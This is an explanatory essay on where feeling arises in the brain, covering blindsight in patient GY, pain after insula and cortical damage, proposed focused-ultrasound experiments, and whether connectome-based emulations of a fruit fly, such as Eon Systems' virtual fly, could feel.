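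Singer and Damasio have since argued that bodily feeling depends on an unusual kind of signaling. Signals from the internal organs travel mostly along fibers with little or no myelin, the fatty insulation that speeds up electrical pulses in many cortical fibers. A thick myelinated fiber can carry a signal at about 100 meters a second, compared with about one meter a second for an unmyelinated fiber. Without full insulation, fibers are also open to influences that a wiring diagram doesn't show. Chemical messengers can drift through the surrounding fluid and act on cells they aren't directly connected to (volume transmission), and the electric field of one fiber can affect its neighbors (ephaptic coupling).

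Singer and Damasio think that neural signals and signals from the rest of the body mingle in this way in the nucleus tractus solitarius, a cell group in the medulla that receives input from the heart, lungs and gut. Sal-Sarria and colleagues propose that the same happens in the PAG. On this view, the mingling produces a slow, continuous representation of the body's condition, unlike the rapid, separate signals of the cortex. If this is right, the lack of myelin in a fetus's cortex is no argument against fetal feeling.

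The evidence for a special link between slow signaling and feeling is indirect. Lightly myelinated fibers carry the signals for the sharp first pain of a pinprick, and unmyelinated fibers carry those for the burning pain that follows, so pain isn't limited to unmyelinated fibers. Counting lightly myelinated fibers as part of the slow system accounts for the first pain, but it also blurs the contrast with the cortex. Even if most bodily feelings depend on slow signals to the brain, the feelings could still arise from how the brain processes those signals.

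The claim's implications for emulation depend on why slow signaling matters. If it matters because of the patterns of activity it produces, a programmer can simulate it with equations for diffusing chemicals and electric fields. That would require measurements of where the messengers go and which cells respond to them, which a map of synapses doesn't provide. If feeling requires actual chemicals from a living body, no simulation would feel anything, however detailed.

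Current brain models mostly leave out neuromodulation, so both Solms and the Damasios give us some reason to doubt that a midbrain model built from wiring alone would feel. On Solms's theory, the model could not adjust precision, and on the Damasios' theory, it would have no continuous sense of a body. Adding neuromodulators and a simulated body to make the model behave more realistically would remove both reasons.

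## Blindsight and pain after cortical damage

People who lose part of the cortex, unlike children with hydranencephaly, can often describe what is missing from their experience. Their reports are the best evidence for the cortex-centered view. Someone with damage to the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, usually reports seeing nothing in part of the visual field. Yet some of these people can correctly guess where an object is in that area or which way it is moving far more often than chance. The psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz named this ability blindsight. People with blindsight can also distinguish shapes, attend to things they say they cannot see, and sort faces by emotional expression, as Freeman, Odegaard and colleagues (2025) report in *Transcranial Focused Ultrasound for Identifying the Neural Substrate of Conscious Perception*.

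If people with blindsight describe their experience accurately, a brain can use vision without visual experience. An emulated midbrain might likewise turn toward a moving target or flee from a looming shadow without experiencing anything.

### Three tests of patient GY

Much of the evidence about blindsight comes from a man researchers call GY. A road accident when he was eight destroyed most of his left primary visual cortex, and he reports no ordinary sight in most of the right half of his visual field.

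Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey (1997) tested GY in two ways. In a yes-or-no test, he said whether a target had appeared. In a two-interval test, the target always appeared in one of two time periods, and he had to choose which. The two-interval test is easier for anyone because it provides two noisy impressions to compare instead of one to judge.

Signal detection theory, a standard account of how people pick out signals from noise, predicts how much easier it should be. The theory measures sensitivity with a quantity written d′. This is the gap between the average internal response when a target is present and the average response when it is absent, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. The prediction is

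d′(two-interval) = √2 × d′(yes or no).

An unbiased observer with a yes-or-no d′ of 1 would be right about 69% of the time in the yes-or-no test and 76% in the two-interval test. GY did much worse on the yes-or-no test than his two-interval score predicted. He had enough visual information to choose between two intervals, but he could not use it nearly as well to say whether anything was there.

Navindra Persaud and colleagues then let GY bet on his own answers. He was correct 75% of the time, so he could have done well by betting more when he was right and less when he was wrong, but he failed to do this. In *Consciousness doesn't do that* (2026), Matthias Michel stresses that GY bet much more sensibly when Persaud's team made the task equally hard in his intact field. Neither a general inability to bet nor a low score alone therefore explains his difficulty.

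The third test is the hardest to explain as weak vision. Persaud and Cowey showed GY a striped pattern in the upper or lower part of his visual field and told him to name the *opposite* location. He followed this rule easily in his intact field. In his blind field he tended to name the pattern's real location, so he scored below chance, and he did worse as the pattern's contrast increased. Higher contrast normally improves weak vision, but in GY's blind field it seems to have strengthened an automatic response that he could not override.

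### How much behavior can go on unseen

The superior colliculus can help guide behavior after visual cortex is lost. But the blindsight patient GY kept the rest of his cortex, and other pathways carry signals from the thalamus to visual areas beyond the damaged one. His case shows that vision can guide action without *reported* experience, but not that the midbrain alone guided his actions.

The cortex also processes some information unconsciously. Patient DF had damage to visual areas that normally help people recognize shapes. She could not say how wide an object was, but she opened her hand to the correct width when she reached for it. Cortex-centered theorists therefore do not claim that every cortical process is conscious, and an emulation of cortex could process a great deal of information without experiencing it.

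Even learning from reward may not require awareness. *Consciousness doesn't do that* discusses a study by Kato and colleagues in which monkeys with blindsight learned to move their eyes to a hidden area, helped by a cue they apparently did not see. They kept searching after they had found the area, which suggests they did not know the cue had appeared. This is a bigger problem for the subcortical view than GY's guesses, because learning from reward was central to Panksepp's case that stimulating the midbrain makes animals feel something.

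Michel and the neuroscientist Stephen Fleming also argue from timing that unconscious vision guides the quickest reactions. A later event can change how a person sees an earlier one. A shape that appears 70 milliseconds after another can make the first invisible. In one set of experiments, a pair of lines shown 450 milliseconds after another pair changed how the first pair looked, so the brain must still have been working out what the person would see. But people can begin to move their eyes toward a face within about 100 milliseconds.

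Fleming and Michel's reply to commentators, *Looking ahead*, discusses how far their conclusions apply to other senses. Their argument applies only partly to pain. People pull a hand away from a hot plate before they feel pain, so the withdrawal doesn't depend on the pain. But the pain may last for hours, during which they protect the hand and look for relief. We can learn little about what controls this later behavior from the speed of the first reaction.

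### Whether the patients really see nothing

GY sometimes said he had a feeling that something had happened in his blind field. The philosopher Ian Phillips (2021) argues that blindsight is very poor conscious vision, and that patients say they see nothing because they are cautious about faint and unfamiliar impressions. Morten Overgaard and colleagues (2008) tested another patient with a scale that let her rate how clearly she saw each stimulus, instead of answering "seen" or "unseen." Her accuracy rose with the clarity she reported, which suggests that she had some experience of the stimuli.

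An inconsistent standard for saying yes might explain GY's results on the yes-or-no test. If he demanded a stronger impression on some trials than on others, his score would fall. His score on the two-interval test would fall less, because he could choose the interval with the stronger impression. Freeman and colleagues mention a similar explanation for the weak link between blindsight patients' confidence and their accuracy. Caution alone would not explain GY's yes-or-no results, because d′ is meant to separate sensitivity from willingness to say yes.

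Faint experience is a weaker explanation for GY's results in the test where he had to name the opposite location. If a dim impression had told him where the pattern was, a brighter pattern should have helped him follow the rule. GY may have had some experience in his blind field, but it doesn't seem to have controlled his answers. The evidence for this failure comes largely from GY alone, and his brain had many years to reorganize after his injury.

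Defenders of the subcortical view can also accept that GY sees nothing. Many of them think the cortex processes a large amount of information and sends the result to a bottleneck in the deep brain, where it becomes conscious. According to Scientific American, this is how they explain why experience seems so much simpler than the information that reaches the senses. On this account, GY is blind because the cortex no longer delivers visual information to the bottleneck.

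That explains the loss of detailed sight, but the colliculus still receives some signals directly from the eyes. If the upper brainstem can produce simple experience by itself, we might expect GY to see at least a dim glow. Michel told Scientific American that even an experience of dim light "would require something like the cortex," and blindsight is a good reason to take that claim seriously.

Those who disagree could answer with an experiment by James Sprague (1966). He removed the visual cortex and nearby areas from one side of cats' brains, and the cats stopped responding to objects on the opposite side of space. When he then destroyed the superior colliculus on the undamaged side, they began to turn toward those objects again. Apparently the colliculus on the injured side had been able to guide the cats all along, but the other colliculus had suppressed it. GY's midbrain might be disrupted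 in a similar way. However, Sprague restored the cats' orienting and couldn't tell whether they had also regained the kind of sight that GY lacks.

### Why feeling might differ from sight

Solms thinks vision is the wrong place to start studying consciousness, because a brain can process an image unconsciously, whereas he considers feelings intrinsically conscious. For example, a person's eyes can move in response to a visual signal they are unaware of, but an ache doesn't seem to be an ache unless someone feels it.

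This is plausible as a remark about the word "feeling," but we can't use it to determine which brain processes are feelings. LeDoux and others can agree that all fear is felt and still deny that the midbrain's reaction to a threat is fear. Patients with blindsight can sort unseen faces by expression, so at least some emotional information affects behavior without a conscious image of the face. Solms can reply that a patient may feel a slight unease without knowing the cause. To test that, researchers would have to ask patients whether their feelings changed, as well as what they saw.

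The effects of brain damage give him a better argument than the claim that feelings are conscious by definition. Damage to primary visual cortex blinds people in a predictable part of the visual field. If pain depended on the cortex in the same way, damage to some cortical area should remove it just as predictably, but neurologists have not found such an area.

### What the leading theories require

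Three families of theory give different reasons for thinking that GY's blind field produces no experience.

According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialized systems that work in parallel and unconsciously. Paul and colleagues explain that these systems can handle familiar situations on their own. When something new comes up, the brain selects some information and broadcasts it to all of them, and that information becomes conscious. In the best-known neural version of the theory, the broadcast depends on a sudden surge of activity across frontal and parietal areas of the cortex. Signals from GY's blind field can bias his guesses, but they never become available for a flexible response such as naming the opposite location.

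Higher-order theories hold that a mental state becomes conscious when the brain represents itself as being in that state. To feel the pain of a burn, the brain would need to represent itself as sensing the burn, in addition to receiving the signal from the skin. These theories usually locate such representations in the prefrontal cortex and nearby association areas. GY's failed bets fit these theories well, since he could respond to the target but had little idea whether his response was right.

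According to recurrent processing theory, signals first sweep from early visual areas to higher ones without causing experience. Experience begins when the higher areas send signals back and the exchange sustains itself. The theory does not require the prefrontal cortex to take part. Damage to the primary visual cortex removes one end of this exchange, so blindsight is roughly what the theory predicts.

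| Theory | What the cortex usually contributes | An isolated midbrain |
|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | Frontal and parietal areas broadcast information across the brain | No experience, unless the midbrain turns out to have a workspace of its own |
| Higher-order | Prefrontal and association areas represent the brain's own states | No experience, unless the midbrain represents its own states in a suitable way |
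| Recurrent processing | Higher and lower sensory areas exchange signals | Probably no experience, but the reason for excluding it is less clear |

The conditions in the last column matter because most of these theories began as accounts of the human cortex. Paul and colleagues point out that a theory typically specifies both a function and the tissue that performs it, and that we have to decide which matters before we apply the theory to other animals. We have to make the same decision for an emulated midbrain. If the function matters, being outside the cortex does not by itself rule the midbrain out.

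Higher-order theorists disagree about how much self-representation experience requires. Peter Carruthers sets the requirement high enough to exclude most animals, while others allow simpler forms. Some of the brain's self-monitoring also happens outside the cortex. Freeman and colleagues cite recordings from the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus, in monkeys that could opt out of judging a difficult image. The pulvinar responded less when they did, so its activity may have tracked their confidence. But the pulvinar lies outside the midbrain and works closely with the cortex, so these recordings give little reason to think a midbrain alone has higher-order states.

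Excluding an isolated midbrain is harder to justify under recurrent processing theory. The mouse colliculus contains neurons that excite one another and sustain a threat signal, which is a kind of recurrence. A defender of the theory can say that experience needs exchanges between areas that represent the world at different levels of detail. That restriction is sensible, but it adds a condition beyond recurrence, and the midbrain might meet some version of it too.

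Integrated information theory links consciousness to how much information a system integrates as a whole. It therefore emphasizes the densely connected cortex but does not exclude subcortical structures.

### A flaw in the evidence for the cortex

Supporters of these theories have not agreed on a location within the cortex. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* reviews 37 articles, published between 2001 and 2025, on recordings from electrodes inside people's brains. It finds no consensus even about whether the neural basis of conscious perception includes the prefrontal cortex.

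Researchers usually make a stimulus invisible by weakening the brain's response to it, for example by flashing it too briefly or covering it with another image. Seen stimuli therefore produce stronger signals than unseen ones at many stages of processing. Some of the cortical activity that researchers link to consciousness may reflect only those stronger signals.

Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham (2006) tried to separate reported awareness from task performance. They used two timings of a masking image at which people identified a shape about equally well but reported seeing it more often at one timing than the other. Only the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe, differed in activity along with those reports. This result favors higher-order and workspace theories. But experiments of this type usually produce differences of only a few percentage points in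 reported visibility, so it is easy to read too much into a single positive result.

Michel applies the same objection to much research on animal minds. *Consciousness doesn’t do that* questions what he calls The List, a set of abilities that researchers commonly treat as signs of consciousness. The List includes play, learning from reward, and trade-offs between competing motives, all of which defenders of the subcortical view cite. Michel argues that many experiments show only that these abilities fail when signals are weak.

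Trace conditioning is one of Michel's examples. An animal hears a tone, waits through a short silence, and then receives a puff of air to the eye. It can learn to link the two during sleep and even under anesthesia, though researchers once thought this learning required consciousness. Michel argues that linking events across a gap is harder than linking events that overlap, so it requires a stronger signal. Distraction weakens the signal, so it prevents trace conditioning before it prevents learning about overlapping events.

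Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, praises Michel's paper but questions its central claim. Michel considers the objection that signal strength may be part of what consciousness is. If so, controlling for it would remove part of what is being studied, as holding bone length constant would in a study of height. Michel replies that signal strength and consciousness can vary separately. GY's two visual fields seem to be an example, since he can be equally accurate in both, but someone who thinks GY has faint experience in his blind field will be less convinced.

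Even if Michel is right, an ability that sometimes occurs unconsciously can still be evidence of feeling, provided animals that feel are more likely to show it than animals that don't. His argument rules out concluding that an animal feels merely because it can learn from reward, but it allows weaker evidence to accumulate. In the human research he reviews, only two abilities seem to be good candidates for requiring consciousness: judging one's own accuracy, and overriding an automatic response to follow a new rule. If a decorticate animal could do either, that would support the subcortical view much more than play or lever pressing does.

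### Causing pain by stimulating the cortex

The two views conflict most directly over pain. If the cortex produces pain, stimulating the part responsible should hurt, and destroying that part should relieve pain.

Stimulating the cortex does sometimes cause pain. Laure Mazzola and colleagues (2012) reviewed 4,160 stimulations in 164 people who had electrodes in their brains because of epilepsy, and about 1.4% caused pain. The painful sites were concentrated in the rear part of the insula and the neighboring inner part of the parietal operculum, a fold of cortex just above the insula. Penfield had seldom caused pain when he stimulated the exposed surface of the brain, and his electrodes could not easily reach these deep areas.

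This is the best direct evidence that cortical activity can cause pain without an injury. But as with stimulation of the periaqueductal gray, the pain may arise somewhere else, perhaps in the brainstem.

Electrical stimulation of visual cortex readily makes people see flashes, and seizures in sensory areas can make them see or hear things. Pain, however, is an uncommon result of cortical stimulation and an uncommon symptom of seizures. Mark Baron and Marshall Devor (2022) take this as evidence that pain may arise in the brainstem rather than the cortex, with the cortex supplying information to it. But pain would also be uncommon in these cases if it required a particular pattern of activity across several areas, because a crude current at one point would usually fail to produce that pattern, wherever it was located.

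### Pain that no longer bothers people

Damage to the cortex can separate the sensory part of pain, such as where it hurts and whether it burns or stabs, from the affective part, which is how bad it feels. Suffering depends mainly on the affective part.

People with pain asymbolia recognize a painful stimulus but don't react as though it matters. Marcelo Berthier and colleagues (1988) described six such patients, all with damage to one hemisphere that included the insula. They could tell sharp from dull and say that a stimulus was painful, but they failed to pull away or showed no appropriate emotion, and some smiled. A natural reading is that the cortex is needed for pain to feel bad, but the patients may instead have lost the motivation to protect their bodies, or felt worse than their reactions showed.

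Markus Ploner and colleagues (1999) reported a nearly opposite case in a 57-year-old man whose stroke had damaged the areas of cortex that process touch for his left side. When the researchers applied painful laser pulses to his left hand, he could not say what kind of sensation he felt and did not accept words such as "burning" or even "slight pain." Yet he described a clearly unpleasant feeling, somewhere between his fingertips and his shoulder, that he wanted to avoid.

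Unlike GY, who could locate a target without apparently seeing it, Ploner's patient felt something bad that he could barely locate or describe. A person can therefore suffer without the cortical areas that normally identify and locate pain. But the patient's stroke spared the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, which many researchers associate with the unpleasantness of pain.

### Feeling after the insula is gone

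Antonio Damasio, Hanna Damasio and Daniel Tranel (2013) studied a man they called Patient B, who still felt pain, pleasure and ordinary emotions after a viral infection of the brain destroyed his insula on both sides. They were testing whether the insula produces all bodily feeling, in which case he should have felt neither pain nor pleasure. They concluded that basic feeling arises first in subcortical structures, and that the cortex repeats it and connects it to memory, imagination and decisions.

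Justin Feinstein and colleagues (2016) studied a patient who was missing even more of the suspected areas, with extensive damage on both sides to the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and the amygdala. His own reports, facial expressions, voice, attempts to withdraw and automatic bodily responses all indicated that he felt pain. His reactions were at times stronger than normal, which led the researchers to suggest that the missing areas help to regulate pain rather than produce it.

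These two patients rule out the claim that pain always depends on the insula. Feinstein's patient also makes it very unlikely that pain requires an intact anterior cingulate. The two cases also make pain asymbolia harder to interpret, because patients who lost the insula on one side stopped caring about pain, while people who lost it on both sides still cared. Asymbolia may depend on damage to nearby areas or connections, or doctors may have examined asymbolic patients before their brains had time to adapt.

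Both patients kept large parts of their cortex, including areas that process touch, so neither comes close to being a person without a cortex. Sahib Khalsa and colleagues (2009) had already found that such areas might compensate for the damaged ones. They gave a patient with damage to the insula and anterior cingulate a drug that made his heart beat faster, and he could feel the change. When they numbed the skin over his heart, he no longer noticed it. He seems to have sensed his heartbeat partly through his skin, which sends signals to the surviving touch areas in the cortex.

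A cortex-centered theorist can therefore say that pain depends on several cortical areas, any of which can take over when others fail. *What might decorticate rats tell us about the distribution of consciousness?* makes the same point about consciousness in general, arguing that if no single area is responsible for it, damage to one area shouldn't abolish it. This reply is reasonable, but each further patient who feels pain despite lacking a suspected area forces the theorist either to name a new area or to appeal to the cortex as a whole, which is very hard to test in people.

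Judging by these patients, leaving the insula and anterior cingulate out of an emulation would not reliably prevent pain if the rest of the cortex and the structures below it were kept. If Feinstein and colleagues are right that these regions help regulate pain, leaving them out could make the pain worse.

### The focused-ultrasound proposal

Michel and Daniel Freeman, a neurophysiologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, disagree about where consciousness arises, but they wrote a joint proposal with Brian Odegaard and Seung-Schik Yoo to investigate the question with focused ultrasound. A device on the head focuses pressure waves through the skull onto one point in the brain. Depending on the timing and intensity of the pulses, the waves may excite or suppress neurons there. Magnetic and electrical stimulation through the skull cannot precisely target structures as deep as the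 periaqueductal gray.

Sound can be focused on a target no smaller than about one wavelength. It travels through soft tissue at about 1,500 meters a second, so at 500,000 cycles a second the wavelength is 3 millimeters. That is small enough, in principle, to target a structure the size of the human periaqueductal gray, but the skull distorts the waves and can widen the affected area to tens of millimeters. Devices with hundreds of sound sources can correct much of this distortion.

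Freeman and colleagues use a simplified pain circuit, in which the anterior cingulate cortex and the periaqueductal gray excite each other, to show why stimulating one area alone is not enough. Researchers would have to excite one area while suppressing the other, or compare how quickly pain follows each kind of stimulation. They might also try to block the fibers between the areas, although nobody has yet shown that ultrasound can do this in people.

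For vision, they propose suppressing both sides of the prefrontal cortex in healthy volunteers and giving them the tests that Azzopardi and Cowey gave GY. Workspace and higher-order theories would gain support if the volunteers could still choose the correct interval but either did unusually badly at saying whether a target was there or became worse at judging when they were right. That result would also give researchers a way to create something like blindsight temporarily, with vision otherwise almost unchanged.

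The subcortical view makes its most distinctive predictions about pain and other feelings.

| Result | Which view it would favor | Main alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|
| People still find a stimulus painful when ultrasound suppresses every cortical area suspected of producing pain | Subcortical | Suppression was incomplete, or another cortical area took over |
| Stimulating the periaqueductal gray stops causing distress when a particular cortical area is suppressed | Cortex-centered | The person still felt distress but could not notice or report it |
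| Suppressing a small part of the upper brainstem removes the badness of pain while the person stays awake and the cortex responds normally | Subcortical | The brainstem reduced pain signals before they reached the cortex, or changed the cortex in a way the recordings missed |
| Someone who lost pain through cortical damage feels it again during subcortical stimulation | Subcortical | Surviving cortex produced the pain |

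Michel has said that the last result would astonish him. It would show that an area he thinks necessary for a person's pain was not. To rule out surviving cortex as an explanation, researchers would need to record its activity at the same time and suppress the areas most likely to be substituting. They would also need to choose the patient carefully. Ploner's patient had lost the sensation of pain on one side but could still feel unpleasantness, so the return of sensation would not show that a lost capacity to suffer had returned.

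Failure to restore pain would be weaker evidence for the cortex's role in pain, because ultrasound might excite the wrong cells or suppress the ones researchers meant to excite. Researchers cannot yet predict its effects reliably. In one study, ultrasound aimed at the visual cortex made people see light, but a later study found no such effect. The pulses can also be audible, which may influence what people report.

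In one experiment on monkeys, 40 seconds of ultrasound changed brain activity for more than an hour. Such long effects would help with tests that take hundreds of trials, but they would be a serious concern if the treatment caused pain or despair. So far, researchers have studied ultrasound and pain mainly to relieve pain, with targets including the insula and the front part of the thalamus. A gentler first experiment could build on those studies. Researchers would suppress cortical and subcortical targets in separate sessions while volunteers rated how strong a brief, tolerable heat pulse felt and, separately, how much it bothered them. If suppressing a brainstem target consistently made the heat bother people less without changing how strong it felt or how the cortex responded to it, a cortex-centered theorist would have to explain why.

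## Simulated fly and fish brains, which have no cortex

Researchers will probably emulate whole small animals long before they emulate a mammal's midbrain. They already have wiring diagrams, called connectomes, for the roundworm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, by September 2025 researchers had also imaged several whole larval zebrafish brains at single-synapse resolution and were correcting errors in the reconstructions.

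Flies and fish have no cortex, so the two views will first conflict over emulations of these animals. If feeling requires a mammalian cortex, a perfect copy of a fly would feel nothing. Of Birch's five positions, R4 allows for feeling in an emulated fish but not in an emulated fly, and R5 allows for it in both. On R5, an emulation's small size would not rule out feeling, since the fly's brain has only about as many neurons as the cubic millimeter of mouse cortex that researchers have mapped.

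### How the fly model works

The best-known fly model comes from *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024). They built it from a connectome of the fly's central brain, a map of which neurons connect and how many synapses each pair shares. The model has 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses.

A connectome does not directly show whether a synapse excites or inhibits the neuron that receives it. Shiu and colleagues used existing predictions of which neurotransmitter each neuron releases to set its output as excitatory or inhibitory.

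They then gave every neuron the same simple rule, known as leaky integrate-and-fire. Let *v* be a neuron's voltage and *g* the input it is currently receiving. Between spikes,

d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *v*₀)) / *T* and d*g*/d*t* = −*g* / τ,

where *v*₀ is the resting voltage of −52 millivolts, *T* is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds. Input pushes the voltage up or down, and both the input and the voltage leak away when nothing new arrives. Each time a neuron fires, *g* in the neurons it connects to changes by 0.275 millivolts per synapse, upward for excitation and downward for inhibition. A neuron fires when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts, and its voltage then returns to −52. Since the threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, a neuron fires only when many synapses excite it at nearly the same time.

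Shiu and colleagues could freely adjust only one value, the 0.275. They took the others from earlier measurements and models and did not train the model.

Researchers tested the model by activating its sugar-sensing neurons. In a living fly, sugar triggers extension of the proboscis, the tube the fly feeds through. The motor neuron that lifts the proboscis fired in every run of the model. When the researchers randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one run out of 100, which is strong evidence that the response depends on the fly's actual wiring.

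In another test, the team compared the model with living flies whose neurons they could switch on with light. The model predicted that 11 of 106 cell types would make the fly lift its proboscis, and 10 of them did. Only four of the other 95 did. Of all 164 predictions the team could check, 91% were right. That figure is high partly because the model correctly predicted that many cell types would have no effect, and it falls to 84% without this experiment.

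The model also responds differently to sweet and bitter tastes. Adding a bitter taste to a sweet one suppresses the motor neuron, and the two tastes activate separate sets of neurons except for two that they share. The tests only traced how each taste affects a movement, so they give no reason to think that the tastes have valence for the model, or that bitterness is bad *for* it.

### What Eon Systems added

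Philip Shiu now leads engineering at the San Francisco company Eon Systems. In March 2026, Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross posted a video of a virtual fly that walks toward food, stops to clean dust from its antennae, walks on and eats. ISPR's *Researchers upload model of fly's brain to Matrix* (2026) quotes his claim that the video showed "multiple distinct behaviors driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics."

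The company explained the method a few days later in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The team joined Shiu's model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. The brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. Virtual sugar on the legs or proboscis activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae. The program calculates which other neurons fire. A few output neurons then steer the body, set its forward speed, or start grooming or feeding. The resulting movement changes the virtual fly's sensory input for the next cycle.

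The brain model doesn't work out how to move each leg. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turn its simple commands into steps.

Eon Systems openly lists the demonstration's limits:

- The neurons are much simpler than real ones, and their transmitters are predictions.
- Hunger, arousal, hormones, learning and other influences on a fly's behavior are largely missing.
- The team chose by hand how strongly a stimulus drives the sensory neurons and how strongly the output neurons drive the body.
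- The body responds to only a few of the more than 1,000 descending neurons that carry commands out of a fly's brain.
- A model of the fly's visual system supplies input to the brain but has little effect on behavior.
- The results do not prove that wiring alone is enough to recover everything a fly does.

The virtual fly also cannot flee, so the demonstration lacks the behavior most relevant to fear. In the brain model alone, neurons that detect an approaching object activate escape neurons, but the team has not yet given the body an escape response.

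### How much the brain model contributes

The Carboncopies Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes brain emulation, responded with *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. It calls the demonstration a puppet effect, in which the brain model switches on routines already built into the body. Even a noisy or badly timed signal can produce a neat step, because the body's controllers smooth it. The virtual world may also be so simple that only one action makes sense at any moment, so the fly never has to choose.

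The Carboncopies Foundation also points out that the glowing neurons in the video belong to the separate model of the visual system. Eon Systems concedes that this model's activity is "somewhat 'decorative,'" so viewers were mostly watching neurons that had little to do with the fly's behavior.

The objection that the fly is a puppet holds for walking but is weaker for feeding. Shiu's models with shuffled wiring almost never activated the proboscis, so the real wiring determines when sugar triggers feeding. To show the same for the embodied fly, Eon would have to run it with shuffled wiring and publish the result.

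*The digital sphinx*, by a team led by Bing Wen Brunton at the University of Washington, illustrates the point about walking more vividly. The team connected a network based on the 302 neurons of a roundworm to a virtual fly's body. They kept the worm's network fixed and used reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for getting closer to a goal, to train a second network between it and the fly's legs. The fly walked, even though roundworms have no legs.

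The preprint's reviewers supported its warning but criticized its lack of controls. The team had not tested random wiring in place of the worm's, so it is unclear whether the worm's network contributed anything. One reviewer noted that worms move by rhythmic bending, so the network might supply a rhythm useful for walking too.

The sphinx doesn't exactly copy Eon's method either. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning, whereas the company describes controllers trained by imitation and connections set by hand. In the same article, Shiu accepts that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggests calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

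Limping or guarding a wound is some evidence of pain in a living animal because nobody arranged for the animal to do it. If engineers train a virtual body to limp, the limp mainly shows that the training worked. So to look for signs of feeling in virtual animals, we have to examine what happens in the brain model.

### What the fly model would need in order to feel

Shiu's model was built to trace the path from a taste or a touch to a movement. Most theories that allow that a fly could feel require much more than such a path.

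| Feature | Shiu's model | Eon's virtual fly |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous activity | None | None described apart from responses to the virtual world |
| Sleep and waking | None | None described |
| Neuromodulators | Not modeled | Largely missing |
| Hunger and other internal states | None | Largely missing |
| Ranking of needs | Bitter can override sweet, but there are no needs | Grooming interrupts the walk to food, but there are no needs |

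Without input, every neuron in Shiu's model is silent, whereas a living brain is active all the time. Weak activation of the sugar neurons makes 45 neurons fire, and the strongest activation makes 455 fire, less than 0.4% of the total. Simulated brains can also be constantly active. *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* (Huang et al., 2019) describes a simulation of 20,089 fly neurons in the resting state.

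The silence of the model's neurons causes errors even in the feeding circuit. Phantom neurons make a living fly extend its proboscis, probably by inhibiting a neuron that normally suppresses the movement. In the model, the suppressing neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it has no effect.

The model also leaves out neuromodulators. It failed to predict that a neuron type called Usnea helps start feeding. When Shiu and colleagues disabled a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides, a class of chemical messenger, the flies fed as if the neuron had been silenced. Neuromodulators therefore matter even for feeding, one of the behaviors the model reproduces best.

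It may matter much more for mood. Paul and Mendl (2016), in *If insects have phenomenal consciousness, could they suffer?*, describe experiments in which fruit flies' defensive behavior grew stronger each time a shadow passed over them and continued after the shadow had gone. Honeybees that researchers had shaken became more "pessimistic," meaning they treated an ambiguous smell as more likely to be bad.

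Paul and Mendl suggest that such states could arise without feeling, through changes in the background firing of dopamine neurons that shift a fly between approach and avoidance. Shiu's model can't reproduce even this unfelt version of a mood, because it has no background firing to change and a dopamine neuron's output has the same fast effect as any other neuron's. The model also can't learn, so the tenth shadow would affect it much as the first did.

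Hunger would be fairly easy to imitate. Shiu's group had earlier found that hunger acts mainly on the sugar-sensing neurons and a few of the neurons they connect to. A programmer could turn up those neurons' response to make the virtual fly eat more readily, but this would only be a setting the programmer chose. It would be more like a need if the virtual fly used up energy, grew hungrier until it ate, and sometimes had to put off eating for something more urgent. On Solms's theory, feeling consists in ranking needs this way, so he should start to worry about a virtual fly that does this.

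Newer data could help someone build such a fly. *Distributed control circuits across a brain and cord connectome* (2026) maps the fly's brain together with its nerve cord, the insect counterpart of a spinal cord. The map includes hormone-releasing cells and neurons that act on the internal organs.

Even a supporter of R5 has little reason for concern about the current Eon fly, because it has no lasting internal state that could go well or badly for it.

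### Whether the central complex does the midbrain's work

A better fly model would be worrying only if real flies can feel. The most influential neurological argument that they can is Barron and Klein's *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* (2016). It builds on Merker's theory that the midbrain produces experience by combining information about the animal's surroundings, body and needs into one picture that guides its next action. Barron and Klein argue that structures in the insect brain, above all the central complex, do the same job.

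*Can insects teach us about the origins of consciousness?* (World Economic Forum, 2016), a popular version of Barron and Klein's argument, explains that the central complex combines memory, bodily needs and perception so that the insect can select an action. A bee uses the resulting picture of itself in space to navigate. Barron and Klein conclude that if the midbrain's way of combining information is enough for experience in vertebrates, it should be enough in insects too.

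Merker had previously written that insects lacked central mechanisms of this kind, but in *Insects join the consciousness fray* (2016) he accepts that the central structures of the insect brain are plausible candidates for sentience. He doesn't think their small size counts against them. He estimates that a full-resolution black-and-white image from one human eye contains only about 164,000 picture elements, so a useful picture of the world might not need many neurons.

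Merker also suggests that physiologists could check whether signals about the world, the body and the insect's needs meet in a single map centered on the animal. Others could look for an insect version of absence seizures, in which a waking insect temporarily lost its more flexible behavior but kept its automatic behavior. He thinks this would be about as close as outside observation could come to demonstrating sentience in an insect.

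Shiu's model covers the whole central brain, including the central complex, but its published tests concern taste and touch. *The case for emulating insect brains* (Collins 2019) describes a separate model of two parts of the central complex that track which way a fly is heading. The model's activity settled into stable patterns like those in living flies. A heading signal is a small part of what Barron and Klein describe, since it carries no information about what the fly needs.

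Barron and Klein's argument draws on Merker's theory, so weaknesses in the human evidence for that theory also weaken their argument. Birch (2020), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, points to the remnants of cortex in children with hydranencephaly and to blindsight. Barron and Klein also cite brain scans of people waking from anesthesia, which showed activity in midbrain structures. But the scans also showed activity in the anterior cingulate cortex. The people opened their eyes on command, which showed that they could respond, but they were not awake enough to describe any experience.

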